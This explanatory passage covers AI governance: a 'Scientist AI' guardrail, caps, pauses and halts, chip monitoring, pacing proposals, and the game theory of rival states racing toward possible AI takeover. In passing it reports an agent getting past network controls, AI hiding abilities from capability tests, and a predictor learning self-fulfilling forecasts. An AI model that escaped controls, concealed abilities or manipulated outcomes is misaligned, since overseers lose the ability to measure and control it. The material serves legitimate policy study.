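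Scientist AI would weigh several theories by their probability instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose an AI agent proposes a chemistry experiment. One theory has a 90 percent chance of being right and implies a 0.1 percent risk of a serious accident. Another has a 10 percent chance and implies a 20 percent risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or about 2.1 percent. If people had set the limit at 1 percent, Scientist AI would block the experiment, while a system that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

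Bengio and his colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. They also want it to help scientists with research and help people design superintelligent systems more safely.

A system that only makes predictions could still influence events. If it forecast that a candidate would lose an election, some of her supporters might stay at home. The system might then learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, its designers would have it answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. They would also keep its training separate from the effects of its answers, so it could not earn a reward by changing what people did. They expect more computing power to make it more accurate and safer, because its training problem has only one best solution.

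If the design works, such a system would have nothing to gain from a power struggle, but people could easily turn it into an agent. Someone could ask which action would be most likely to make them rich, take that action and ask again, or write a program to do this automatically. The guardrail would also protect people only from agents whose owners chose to use it. Companies are building agents because customers will pay for AI that does things, so a less profitable design might need laws to support it. Dung and Mai add that researchers still have to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with current training methods, since the long-term plan is to train it from scratch.

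### Caps, pauses and halts

People who want to stop AI from becoming too strong propose different kinds of limits. A capability cap would let companies build AI only up to a certain level. A pause would stop development for a fixed period, or until researchers had solved some problem. A full halt would stop it everywhere, with no date for starting again.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a full halt, because they think nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. In their book, they propose an international agreement to monitor powerful AI chips. Nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without being monitored, and the agreement would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI. Member countries would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules if its owners refused to shut it down.

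| Limit | What inspectors would have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cap | What each new AI can do | Tests miss some abilities, and an AI may hide others |
| Pause | Whether anyone is running a large training job | Rivals can stockpile chips and start again at full speed |
| Full halt | Who owns powerful chips and who is doing forbidden research | It has to last, while secret research makes each chip more useful |

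Cappelen and colleagues warn that any line between permitted and forbidden AI will be fuzzy. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would also outlaw much harmless software. Governments could instead limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than a system's abilities.

A limit of eight chips would leave a wide safety margin. Eight chips would need about 12,000 years to complete one of the largest training runs, based on the rough figures for 2026 used earlier. A company would need about 350,000 chips to finish in 100 days, and the buildings and power lines for them would be hard to hide.

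The margin would shrink as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after five years eight chips could do the same job in about 50 years, and after eight years they could do it in less than two. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research as well as large data centres. The research ban is also the hardest part to enforce, since a few people can develop a new method without any equipment visible to satellites.

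Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of every one. Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would check these. If inspectors checked a random 1 percent of chips, they would almost certainly find a chip from a secret training run that used 1,000, but would have only about a 10 percent chance if the run used ten. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, so governments would have to track them from the factory onwards.

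None of these limits would remove existing AI systems. People could keep running them and use them to look for better training methods.

### Whether an accident would bring a ban

Cappelen and colleagues see three political obstacles to a ban: people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, the rewards for building it are enormous, and anyone who stops alone is still in danger from those who continue. They think a serious accident is one of the likelier ways to overcome these obstacles, because it would persuade doubters and give governments something definite to ban.

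Accidents have sometimes led people to give up a technology. The Hindenburg fire in 1937 helped end passenger travel by airship. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country bans them. To stop people from building superintelligent AI, an accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on a mistake that engineers could correct.

The hacking incidents of 2026 mostly failed the last test because, although they made people more worried about AI, the obvious remedy was a better barrier around the models rather than a ban.

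Vredenburgh thinks waiting for an accident is a bad plan. Officials who left AI unsafe in the hope of a useful disaster would be using its victims merely as a means to help others. If the danger builds up gradually, there may also be no warning before the most serious disaster.

She is equally doubtful that officials would act out of caution alone. If each new AI system adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, a regulator who considers one system at a time may reasonably approve it, since its benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. After a hundred approvals, the total risk is almost 10 percent. The regulator could avoid this by limiting the total risk, but would then have to decide which companies could create the risk allowed under that limit.

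### Slowing down in 2026

Support for slowing AI development has grown inside the industry. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was no emergency yet, just a line on a graph that "weirdos like me believe in". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That September, Amodei called for a slowdown.

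Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

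The 90-day wait would limit how quickly one generation of AI could follow another. If a new generation takes six months to build, the wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would make the cycle about 14 times longer. It would therefore have the most effect when a sudden shift in power is most likely to cause a war. But it would not limit how much stronger each generation could be, and it would help only if evaluators could find a dangerous fault within 90 days. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, which would still allow as many as 26 generations a year.

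The plan has critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Others think Anthropic asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

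In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In September, it again stopped training its most capable models after one of its agents got past the network controls. These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work when something goes wrong. But they lasted days, OpenAI decided when to resume, and they did not restrict its competitors.

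According to Axios, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government has announced a limit on how powerful an AI it may build.

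### Why rival states find it hard to stop

Two countries that want to avoid an AI takeover might still race towards one. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth −100, and a takeover is worth −1,000. If both countries stop, each gets 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win. The chance of a takeover is the same whether one country races or both do.

A country whose rival is racing always does better by racing too, since stopping alone would not remove the danger. If its rival has stopped, it does better by racing only if the chance of a takeover is below about 9 percent. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a stag hunt above it. For the stag hunt, the table shows how much a country must trust its rival to stop before it does better by stopping too.

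| Chance that superintelligence leads to a takeover | How sure a country must be that its rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | Stopping never pays |
| 10 percent | More than 90 percent |
| 20 percent | More than 40 percent |
| 50 percent | More than 10 percent |

The payoffs are invented, but they show why agreement about the danger matters. If both countries expected a disaster, even imperfect inspections could be enough to keep them from racing. If both thought the risk was small, they would race even with perfect inspections. If only one thought so, it would race and the other would have to follow.

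A country that was clearly ahead would also risk a preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reduce this danger without giving up powerful AI, by promising not to use it to threaten other countries' survival.

This promise is hard to believe, like any promise from a side that is growing stronger. If AI made America vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial. New leaders might also break the promise, or the current ones might change their minds, perhaps especially if they find that nobody can stop them.

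A public promise helps only if the country making it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by conquest. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy when the country seemed to benefit. Other states normally punish a country that breaks its promises by refusing to cooperate with it in future, but a country that dominated the world might not need their cooperation. The United States would be more convincing if it made an attack difficult or impossible for itself. For example, it might use hardware that prevented its AI systems from having certain abilities, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models learn to follow.

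The promise doesn't have to be perfect if rivals are unsure about the threat. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would get it, and an even chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival's overall chance of being destroyed is 12.5 percent. If the rival would attack only when that figure was above 10 percent, the United States would need to lower the chance that it would use its advantage to destroy the rival from 50 to just under 40 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the chance of the United States using it that way would have to fall below 10 percent.

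A promise not to build a superintelligence would be easier to check than a promise not to misuse one, because inspectors can count chips but cannot verify a future president's intentions. If the United States lost control of its AI, even a sincere promise not to misuse it would protect nobody, because the promise would not bind the AI. China and the United States therefore each have a self-interested reason to care whether the other's companies can align the AI they build.
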